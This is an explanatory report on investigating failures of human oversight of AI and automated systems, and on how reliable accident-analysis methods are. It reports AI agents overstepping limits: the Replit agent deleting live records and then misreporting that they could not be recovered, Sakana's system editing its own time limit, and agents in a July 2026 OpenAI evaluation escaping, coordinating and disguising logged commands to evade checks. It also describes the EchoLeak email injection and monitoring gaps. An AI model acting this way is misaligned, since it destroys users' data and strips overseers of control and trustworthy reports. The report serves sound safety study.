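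The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked their completion. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. According to the letter, the people preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy. A separate citation review, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI, then missed the false citations.

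That review also missed errors that the firm attributed wholly or partly to people. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including wrong page numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cases. Its writer suspects that lawyers use a "slightly lighter red pen" when software wrote the draft. This would be automation bias, but the firm's letter contains no evidence of it. Since the review also missed ordinary mistakes, it was probably weak for reasons besides AI.

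The reviewers at Sullivan & Cromwell seem to have had more power than Cigna's medical directors. A lawyer can look up a case, see that it does not contain the quotation, and correct the draft. A lapse by the reviewers is therefore a plausible explanation, but "the policy was not followed" only restates what went wrong. The letter does not specify who checked the citations, how long they had, or whether they knew that AI had produced some of the text. The partner who signed it took responsibility for the motion, but that does not establish whose job it was to look up each case.

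Two ordinary records could supply much of this missing information. Lawyers usually record their time in detail for billing, so their entries may show how long anyone spent on the citations. The document's version history would show when the false citations entered the draft. If somebody added them after the citation review, the reviewers never had a chance to catch them, and the firm would need to find out why people could still change the draft at that point.

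### Who absorbs the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Htin applies Elish's concept to the Tempe crash. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had been streaming a programme, which Htin attributes to the loss of attention that comes with watching a reliable system. That explanation is incomplete, because the programme was playing on her account throughout the trip, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. She also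 had some control, since an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time. Elish's concept helps explain why the penalties fell so heavily on the operator, who had the least say over the car's design, but it does not make her blameless.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. The requirement still reassures people, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it would have struggled to justify without human oversight. It also shifts accountability from the officials who chose the algorithm to the staff who work with it. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the system.

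An investigator can look for this effect in the risk assessment written before the purchase. The clinic's assessment might describe a 2% error rate as acceptable "because a doctor approves every rating". If nobody had measured how many errors doctors catch, the doctor's approval made the purchase easier to defend without making patients safer. Cigna's medical directors may have had a similar function. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, so Cigna could not lawfully have issued the denials in those states using the software alone.

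Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that oversight can fail easily, and that bad design can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they conclude that organisations should design the role properly. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. Besides the radiologists who use the tool, its overseers include a senior radiologist, who audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer, who watches for a decline in the tool's performance. These two have defined responsibilities, time set aside for the work and a way to reach frontline staff. Gaube and colleagues also separate three increasingly demanding goals for the reviewer: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A hospital may achieve the first even if it cannot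 achieve the third.

The hospital example illustrates what good design might look like, but it doesn't prove that the design works. Van Terheyden's case provides some real evidence, though it is limited. A doctor who did not work for Cigna and had the medical record reached a decision that led Cigna to pay. But this review came seven months after the test, and only because van Terheyden persisted through two refusals. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

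Cost is a large part of the disagreement. Spending three minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 15,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 47 doctors. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would require hiring many more medical directors. Even if Green's critics are right that well-designed oversight works, Green could still be right that organisations will claim its benefits without paying for it.

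### A lapse or an impossible task?

Investigators can use the substitution test to decide whether the person or the task was at fault. Reason popularised the test and credited it to the aviation specialist Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the reviewer with another competent person who has the same time, information and authority, and ask whether that person would have acted differently. If that person would probably have done the same, the next reviewer is likely to fail in the same way.

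Colleagues' records sometimes show whether another reviewer would have done the same. At Cigna, the other medical directors' totals suggest that a substitute would also have signed denials within seconds. The evidence on Sullivan & Cromwell is weaker. Boies Schiller's lawyers found the errors within about a week, so a competent lawyer could detect them. But as opponents they had a motive to look for mistakes, and perhaps more time than the people who prepared an emergency motion. The investigator needs the billing entries before concluding that the original reviewers lapsed.

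The answer can also depend on when the substitute takes over. A fresh operator who took the wheel in Tempe as the road straightened could have braked in time, which makes the crash look like a lapse. It is less certain that a substitute would have braked in time after starting at the beginning of a long shift, alone, on a route they had already driven dozens of times. The first version tests whether the task was possible at that moment, and the second tests whether an employer could reasonably expect someone to keep doing it. Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones in less than a year, but an investigator would need to know how many operators it employed to judge how typical this was.

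The clinic could run the test as an experiment. It would give 12 doctors the same queue, screen and permissions, with the patient's message in its original place and the jaw ache now visible. Nobody would tell them about the heart attack. The investigator would count how many doctors noticed the problem and, separately, how many got the rating changed before the shift ended:

| Noticed | Changed the rating | Likely interpretation |
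|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | The task was possible, and the original doctor probably lapsed |
| 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 | Doctors can see the problem but lack the power to act |
| 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | The queue, the screen or the doctors' training hides the problem |
| 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | The patient's safety depends on who is on duty |

In the second case, the investigator could repeat the test with one restriction removed. If nine of another 12 doctors succeed when they can change a rating without a second signature, the signature requirement was the main obstacle. A test with 12 people gives only a rough answer, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

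The substitution test can excuse too much. If every medical director signs denials in batches, a substitute would too, so they would all pass. A doctor who knows there is no time to review a claim can still refuse to sign it or report the problem. The investigator should also ask whether the reviewer could have said that the job was impossible, and what happened to anyone who did. A lack of complaints in the files does not mean that reviewers were content. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that PxDx was unfair to patients, but would not give their names because they feared breaking their confidentiality agreements.

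## How does the analysis change when the AI system is an agent?

Suppose the clinic replaces its rating software with an AI agent that can use the appointment diary, the patient records and the text-message service. One evening the doctor asks it to free up urgent appointments for the next day. The agent texts everyone who has a routine appointment to ask for confirmation, marks those who don't answer within an hour as unconfirmed, releases their slots and offers them to patients on the urgent list. The clinic's settings allow each step. By midnight, 60 patients who were asleep or never saw the text, including the woman with the aching jaw, have lost their appointments, and the doctor's screen shows "60 urgent slots created".

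The agent took hundreds of small steps in a few hours, and the harm came from their combination, so an investigator has no single wrong output to examine. The doctor saw only a summary, which was accurate but left out the cancellations. If the clinic had used one agent for the texts and another for the diary, the assumption that silence means a patient no longer needs the appointment could have passed between them without anyone seeing it. A reviewer still has to get the facts, notice the problem, judge it, and act in time, but the investigator must first work out when during the sequence a person could have stepped in.

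The best moment to intervene often comes long before the failure is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where some files were. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A reviewer who first checked the run near the end would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply.

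In 72% of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because an AI model did the annotation. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 37 of them the AI annotation placed the original error earlier than that mistake. An investigator who has found an obvious mistake in an agent's log should therefore keep checking earlier entries.

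### What did the user authorise?

Users tell an agent what they want in ordinary language, while its settings determine which commands it may run. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, calls these the task and operation levels, and distinguishes both from the outcome, the combined result of the operations. The clinic's doctor authorised the task of freeing up appointments, and the settings permitted every operation, but nobody authorised the outcome of 60 cancellations.

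Huang applies the distinction to an incident from July 2025. An entrepreneur was using a coding agent from the software company Replit to build a prototype on top of a database of contacts. He had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 fake user records. It then falsely told him that the lost data was unrecoverable.

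| Level | In the Replit incident | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a prototype within the written limits | The instructions, and whether the agent still had them when it acted |
| Operation | The agent was able to delete live records | Permissions, and which commands needed confirmation |
| Outcome | Real records gone, fake ones added, and the user misinformed | The database before and after, and its backups |

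Huang argues that each operation looked plausible and none triggered a hard stop. On this account, a log could record 47 user approvals but not where they led. This fits the clinic's cancellations well but Replit less well, because a confirmation prompt or a narrower permission could have stopped the deletion of live records. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, classifies the deletion as a prohibited action that the permissions on a live resource allowed. The entrepreneur had stated his limits in the task, but nothing enforced them for individual operations. Huang relies on an article in Fortune, and investigators would need the agent's log to determine whether the agent had lost the entrepreneur's instructions or still had them and acted against them.

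Another of Huang's examples separates those two possibilities. A researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Its memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ended the process by hand. She had noticed the problem, judged it correctly and responded, but she lacked causal power because the stop command was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

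### Causes inside and around the agent

Ezell and colleagues' table of records leaves out the reviewer. They also propose a way to classify the causes of agent incidents, which they illustrate with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending a malicious email.

| Category | What it covers | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools | The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output |
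| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it used | An attacker could put a request into an inbox that Copilot had access to |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Copilot mistook the request for a legitimate one, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway |

Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, and the other two categories help explain why they happen. The word "cognitive" describes observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as people do. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook an existing part of the program (observation) or not realise that subscribers pay every month (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making),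 or leave out the code that handles failed payments (action).

Some causes fit more than one category. If training rewarded the wrong behaviour, an analyst can call that a system factor or a badly defined task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the label that best helps identify a fix. For EchoLeak, the system factors concern Microsoft's software, while the contextual ones concern which outside material Copilot should be able to read.

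The framework applies methods borrowed from human error analysis to the agent, but it has no category for the person supervising it. An investigator therefore also has to ask where the human safeguard was. In EchoLeak there was none at the moment that mattered, because the attack needed no action by the user, so training users to be more careful would not have helped. The investigator would ask who decided that Copilot could handle both outside email and confidential files without a person approving what left the company, and whether anybody was watching outgoing data. If Copilot had asked for approval, the investigator would also ask whether the prompt showed what it was about to disclose and to whom. Outside researchers found the weakness, but a company using Copilot could not have relied on that.

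### Auditing, monitoring and steering

People can oversee an agent by steering it with limits and guidance before it starts, monitoring it as it runs, or auditing its work afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy*, which Passi and Singh wrote for the research institute Data & Society in 2026, examines all three, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

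In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the agent's figures were within the accepted range and a check of the output would have missed the error. The researchers found it by going through the agent's steps. In the 36-person coding experiment, people also often checked the output in ways that could not expose the defect.

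Reading the steps is slow, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. A reviewer with 20 such tasks a day would need more than a working day just to read the logs.

Monitoring adds time pressure, because the reviewer has to interpret the log while the agent keeps working. A well-chosen cue can help. In another laboratory task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks; if they did not, something had gone wrong earlier. But the plot could not reveal every error. Some programming languages start counting at zero and others at one, so an agent that mixed them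 up would attach every label to the wrong video frame while the legs still appeared to alternate. An investigator should ask which cue would have revealed the error and whether it was on the reviewer's screen. The laboratory mostly examined runs after they had finished, so the study offers more direct evidence about audits than about live monitoring.

Steering requires the user to foresee what could go wrong. It includes restricting which files an agent can open, capping its spending and requiring approval for certain actions. These limits are weak if the agent can change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system that automates research, some experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An investigator who finds a limit in the settings should therefore check whether anything outside the agent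 enforced it.

Passi and Singh conclude that companies put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand what an agent has done. A person who cannot tell that something is wrong has no reason to pause the agent. Their fieldwork covered only one laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail in these ways but not how often it does.

### Who was watching in July 2026?

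In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the test environment from the internet, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Agents got out of the environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

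OpenAI's staff were "on the loop", meaning that they supervised the agents but did not approve their individual steps. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff had a relevant signal.

| Date | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no action |
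| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | Responders, who traced it to a hacking evaluation and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal software service had failed, and somebody had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders | They took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
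| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The last alert came too late to help Hugging Face, which had already locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI also had little time to protect itself, because within three hours agents had read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff connected the activity to the breach and notified Hugging Face.

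During the 5 July response, important information did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had known about a message board since 27 June, but OpenAI writes that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response when the company made its repairs. Those repairs would make sense to someone who thought the problem was faulty software, but they did not stop agents from cooperating. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. An analyst using CAST would record the leaders' lack of information as missing feedback and ask why the earlier finding had not reached them.

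OpenAI already used software to monitor its agents' written reasoning, mainly when staff used them for coding and less for research runs, but it did not use this software on these runs. It estimates that its current monitor, which it expanded after the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the people who received one let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

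### Human decisions or agent behaviour?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the incident as a failure of human decisions, in which OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The decision to resume on 7 July has the clearest link to the harm. METR traces the attack to evaluation runs that started on or after that day, so a longer pause would have prevented it. The effect of stopping the run on 27 June is less certain. By then, OpenAI had been training the main model involved in an environment where agents could reach a message board and the internet, and a later run might have had the same result.

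An investigator could also easily judge the responders of 27 June too harshly. The suspicious activity they saw came from a test that asked agents to hack, so it may have seemed like part of the test. OpenAI reports their decision without giving their reasons. An investigator would have to ask them what they could see, whether they had the authority to stop the run, and what consequences a needless stop would have had for them.

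Others see the incident mainly as a warning about what agents do. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the outside investigators also considers it a major warning, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage, the company concluded that alignment (whether its models pursue what their developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

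METR's findings support this concern. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in anyway. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. A reviewer cannot rely on one agent to report another, even when it writes that something is wrong.

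Earlier human decisions also helped cause that behaviour. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as a solved one. The never-solved tasks therefore probably contributed to the behaviour, and a person could have found them before the test began.

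The two readings are compatible. The agents' behaviour created the danger, and the staff's decisions help explain why it continued for so long. But the evidence about the staff is weaker, because OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would not examine OpenAI's own investigation or how well the safeguards worked. METR wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Everything known about the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI, which had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in the week it published its report.

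### How much does an agent's written reasoning prove?

METR could describe the agents' motives because it had their reasoning traces. Their actions alone might have suggested that they were stealing answers to the test. An AI classifier read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

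The agents' reasoning also helped where the record of their actions was false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, so the log showed a different command from the one that had run. They were trying to fool an automated check that they expected in the scoring, but OpenAI was not running it. All the disguised actions that METR found were small trials. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which openly discussed the tampering.

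An investigator cannot count on a model to state its motive in its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models during training for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. If no motive appears in the text, that is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but acknowledged it could have missed stronger examples.

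An agent's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than the reasoning it recorded at the time. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could recover his data. The investigator should compare what an agent writes with records it could not have changed, such as a backup or the logs of any company it contacted.

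An agent's transcripts can also be too long for investigators to read in full. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and its three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Its summaries often took the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they often had to rely on summaries, as the clinic's doctor did.

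### What do reports of agent incidents leave out?

Bouke audited 22 reports of agent incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026, using a model of how an agent comes to exceed its limits. The model treats a run as a series of attempts. After each attempt, the agent has finished the task as approved, stopped safely, done something outside its limits, or carried on. The chance that it exceeds its limits on a given attempt is

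e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries, and b is the chance that its environment lets it succeed.

If an agent attempts a harmful action in 10% of runs and the environment lets 10% of those attempts through, the action succeeds in 1% of runs. The rate is the same for an agent that attempts it in only 1% of runs but works in an environment that blocks nothing. The first agent needs to be changed, while the second needs better safeguards around it. None of the 22 reports gives the number of blocked attempts, so a reader cannot tell which case applies. Blocked attempts are also near misses that could have alerted a reviewer.

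In this model, a reviewer reduces the risk only by stopping the run. At 1% per attempt, with nothing else to end the run, the chance that the agent exceeds its limits within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if a reviewer is watching. If the reviewer has a 4% chance of stopping the run at each attempt, the chance falls to (0.01 / 0.05) × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 20%.

Even rare behaviour becomes likely when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its limits, and they act independently, the chance that at least one will is about 70%. Agents that share what they learn are not independent, so this calculation would not have applied to the agents on OpenAI's message board.

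Nine of the 22 reports do not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, so an investigator cannot tell whether somebody had set an impossible task. Five do not mention whether the agent tried to stop. Another report describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon its task with a command. The command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. If the report had recorded only that the agent continued, readers would have thought it continued because it was persistent, when the cause was a fault in the test.

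Some reports show how long an incident went unnoticed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal during an evaluation. OpenAI detected this nearly eight weeks later, on 11 August, and disclosed it on 24 September. These dates do not show why detection took that long. Bouke's audit covers how each incident came to light, but not who was supposed to be watching or whether that person could have stopped the run.

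## How far can the findings be trusted?

Two investigators can study the same records of an incident and name different causes. Both their method and their knowledge of the outcome affect what they notice. Collections of incidents are also unrepresentative, because they consist mostly of cases that reached the news and include very few in which a reviewer caught the error.

### Knowing how it ended

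Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by telling some people how a historical conflict had ended and asking them how likely that ending had been. They gave it a higher probability than people who had not been told.

Anyone investigating the clinic knows that the patient had a heart attack, so her symptoms look like an obvious warning. Suppose 400 patients a year write to the clinic about nausea, tiredness and some kind of ache, and two of them have heart attacks. An investigator who starts from those two cases finds the warning sign both times, but the doctors have also seen the same symptoms in 398 patients who didn't have a heart attack. The investigator should read a sample of those other messages before calling a doctor careless for missing the warning.

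A chronology of missed warnings can mislead if it leaves out the false alarms. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after a security alert on 27 June 2026. How serious a lapse that was depends partly on how many similar alerts had been harmless and on how different this one looked at the time.

### Where the analyst stops

In the clinic's case, an analyst can trace the doctor's approval to the one-line summary, then to a manager's wish for a faster queue, and then to a health authority's target. The analyst could keep asking "why?" beyond that, and the events themselves don't determine where to stop. Jens Rasmussen, who introduced AcciMap, observed that analysts tend to stop at a familiar cause with a known remedy. The clinic's inquiry might therefore stop at the vendor's software and the vendor's at the doctor's approval, and both accounts could be accurate but incomplete.

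The terms of an inquiry sometimes determine in advance where the analysts must stop. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so its report could not trace the July 2026 attack to decisions about those safeguards. Readers can judge a report more easily if it states where the analysts stopped and whether they lacked the records, authority or time to continue.

The method also influences which causes an analyst finds. The HFACS table of the Tempe crash, for example, left out Arizona's lax rules, which the AcciMap included. *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, by Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP (the theory behind CAST) to an accident in which six students and their teacher drowned while walking through a gorge. The three methods gave significantly different results.

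In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. The causes that the two methods identified overlapped by as little as 8%. The different findings may still be compatible. For example, an AcciMap might record that a manager cut staff, while a STAMP analysis records that the manager had no feedback about workload. But someone who reads only one analysis could easily mistake its list of causes for a complete one.

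### How often do analysts agree?

Even analysts who use the same method often produce different lists. Igene (2021), in *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio*, tested this with patient safety practitioners from Britain's National Health Service. The practitioners analysed an overdose of the antibiotic Septra at an American hospital. A paediatrician had entered the dose in the wrong unit, a pharmacist had clicked past the software's alert, and a nurse had given the drug. The prescribing software was not an AI system, but the pharmacist had the same role as someone reviewing an AI system.

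Three practitioners used ordinary AcciMap, and three others used a version with a fixed list of healthcare categories. Igene compared their analyses in pairs and counted each partial match as half a match. The table also gives the results for the Sewol ferry.

| Incident and method | Agreement on causes | On links between causes | On recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewol, AcciMap | 38% | – | – |
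| Sewol, STAMP | 65% | – | – |
| Overdose, AcciMap | 39% | 16% | 73% |
| Overdose, AcciMap with fixed categories | 34% | 26% | 45% |

The three who used ordinary AcciMap agreed most about events close to the overdose. All three noted the ignored alert and the busy, noisy pharmacy. They also agreed that the software's alerts looked too similar and that it had no maximum dose, but one placed the missing maximum outside the hospital and the other two inside. They had less information about causes further from the event because the account they worked from contained little about the organisation.

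The three analysts agreed more on what to do than on what had gone wrong. All three recommended setting a maximum dose and reducing the pharmacy's workload. Analysts who explain an incident differently may still recommend the same changes, so a recommendation can be more dependable than the diagram behind it. The 73% is a rough figure because it comes from only three people.

Stanton and colleagues had suggested that a standard list of factors would make AcciMaps more consistent. In Igene's test, the group with the list agreed less on causes, and agreement fell to 26% when it also required choosing the same category. Some practitioners found that the categories overlapped. This is weak evidence against such lists because the groups contained different people and one person in the second group wrote terse entries that were hard to interpret.

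*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports a larger test, which used the Tempe crash. Thirty safety practitioners learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, spent an hour analysing the crash with each, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so the practitioners only had to place and connect them. Even so, agreement between analysts was weak to moderate for all three methods. It was significantly higher for CAST, but part of that advantage may come from an easier task. With CAST, the practitioners had only 17 factors and a ready-made control structure, while with AcciMap they had to distribute 37 factors over eight levels. Analysts in a real investigation also have to find the factors, which leaves more room for disagreement.

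In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared practitioners' results for the same three methods with expert analyses and again found weak to moderate agreement. They called for more research before anyone uses such methods with confidence.

### Agreement by chance

Analysts using HFACS appear to agree much more often than people who each write their own list of causes. Five specialists who used it to code 200 reports of drone incidents agreed more than 85% of the time. But HFACS analysts choose from a fixed list, so they sometimes agree by luck, which rarely happens when two people write their own lists.

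Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two analysts. For example, two analysts might read 100 near-miss reports from the clinic and decide separately whether "inattention" applies to each.

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First analyst: no | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 reports. However, each of them answers "yes" only 10% of the time. If they handed out their answers at random at that rate, both would answer "yes" for 1% of reports (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

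κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that Igene uses, 0.44 is "moderate", which is much weaker than "90% agreement" suggests. The analysts agreed on inattention in only five of the 15 reports where at least one of them found it.

The drone specialists decided whether each of 18 categories applied to a report, and on average they found that 7.6 did. At that rate, chance would produce about 51% agreement. If the 85% refers to matching yes-or-no decisions, kappa is roughly 0.7, which counts as good. HFACS is therefore probably more consistent than AcciMap, but by less than the gap between 85% and 39% suggests.

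Analysts can have high agreement on a finding that is wrong. If two analysts read the same news article, which blames the clinic's doctor without mentioning the clipped summary, both may wrongly choose "inattention".

### What does a category of "oversight failures" contain?

Individual investigations take months, so researchers also look for patterns in large collections of incidents. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET study, Hoffmann (2025) sorted cases from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. Three of the study's six mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because it does not suit its setting. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then applied them to a random sample of 200.

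Failures of human oversight are cases where a team of people and machines fails, typically because the person misses a bad output or does not overrule it. Hoffmann gives three main examples.

The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take an English test required for British visas. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. ETS declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classified the rest as questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann considers automation bias a likely cause, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An investigator would also want to know whether staff could clear a flagged test, since they apparently never did.

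NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Many states require prescribers to consult it, and in some states the police can obtain its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the score even when a patient has a legitimate need for medication. They may doubt the score but feel unable to go against it.

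In the third example, the American road safety agency found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. These drivers had too little time to take over, however careful they meant to be.

The three examples need different fixes, so an organisation could not learn what to fix from a count of oversight failures. It is also unclear which incidents belong in that category. Hoffmann discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, under AI failures because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. But judges made the final decisions, and one admitted that a score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence, so another analyst could reasonably call this an oversight failure too. Hoffmann allows an incident to have several mechanisms and links 89 of the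 200 sampled incidents to AI failures, but does not report how often a second analyst would have classified the incidents the same way.

### What did the public record show in 480 incidents?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) asked whether the safeguards that regulators expect had left any trace when AI systems failed. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed older incidents, scams, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases, which left 480 from 2020 to 2026. A program searched the reports for keywords and used other details of each incident to assess nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary American framework.

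For 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It labels these incidents non-compliant, but this is not a legal finding, because the incidents predate the Act's main duties for such systems. A company may also have monitored its system without any journalist mentioning it.

The GDPR results are the most relevant to human oversight, because one of the provisions requires safeguards for people subject to fully automated decisions. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but the public record contained too little evidence to classify 92.2% of them. Keywords can also mislead, because a search for "human review" would find an article complaining that there was none.

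Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the 24 as at least partly compliant with the monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of the others, and suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance. They acknowledge that the group is small and that well-run organisations may be more likely to monitor their systems. The comparison is also partly circular, because they rated compliance with that requirement partly on how the incident came to light, so it cannot show how much monitoring helps.

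### Can a language model find the causes?

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to read them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract what people did in response to each incident. The model found responses in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels from a list of 32.

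These labels describe responses, not causes. They cover what organisations announced as well as what they did. In one published example about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the extracted responses include YouTube's statement that thousands of people would be working to flag content. Extra human review has no label of its own and is grouped with staff training, victim support and media literacy.

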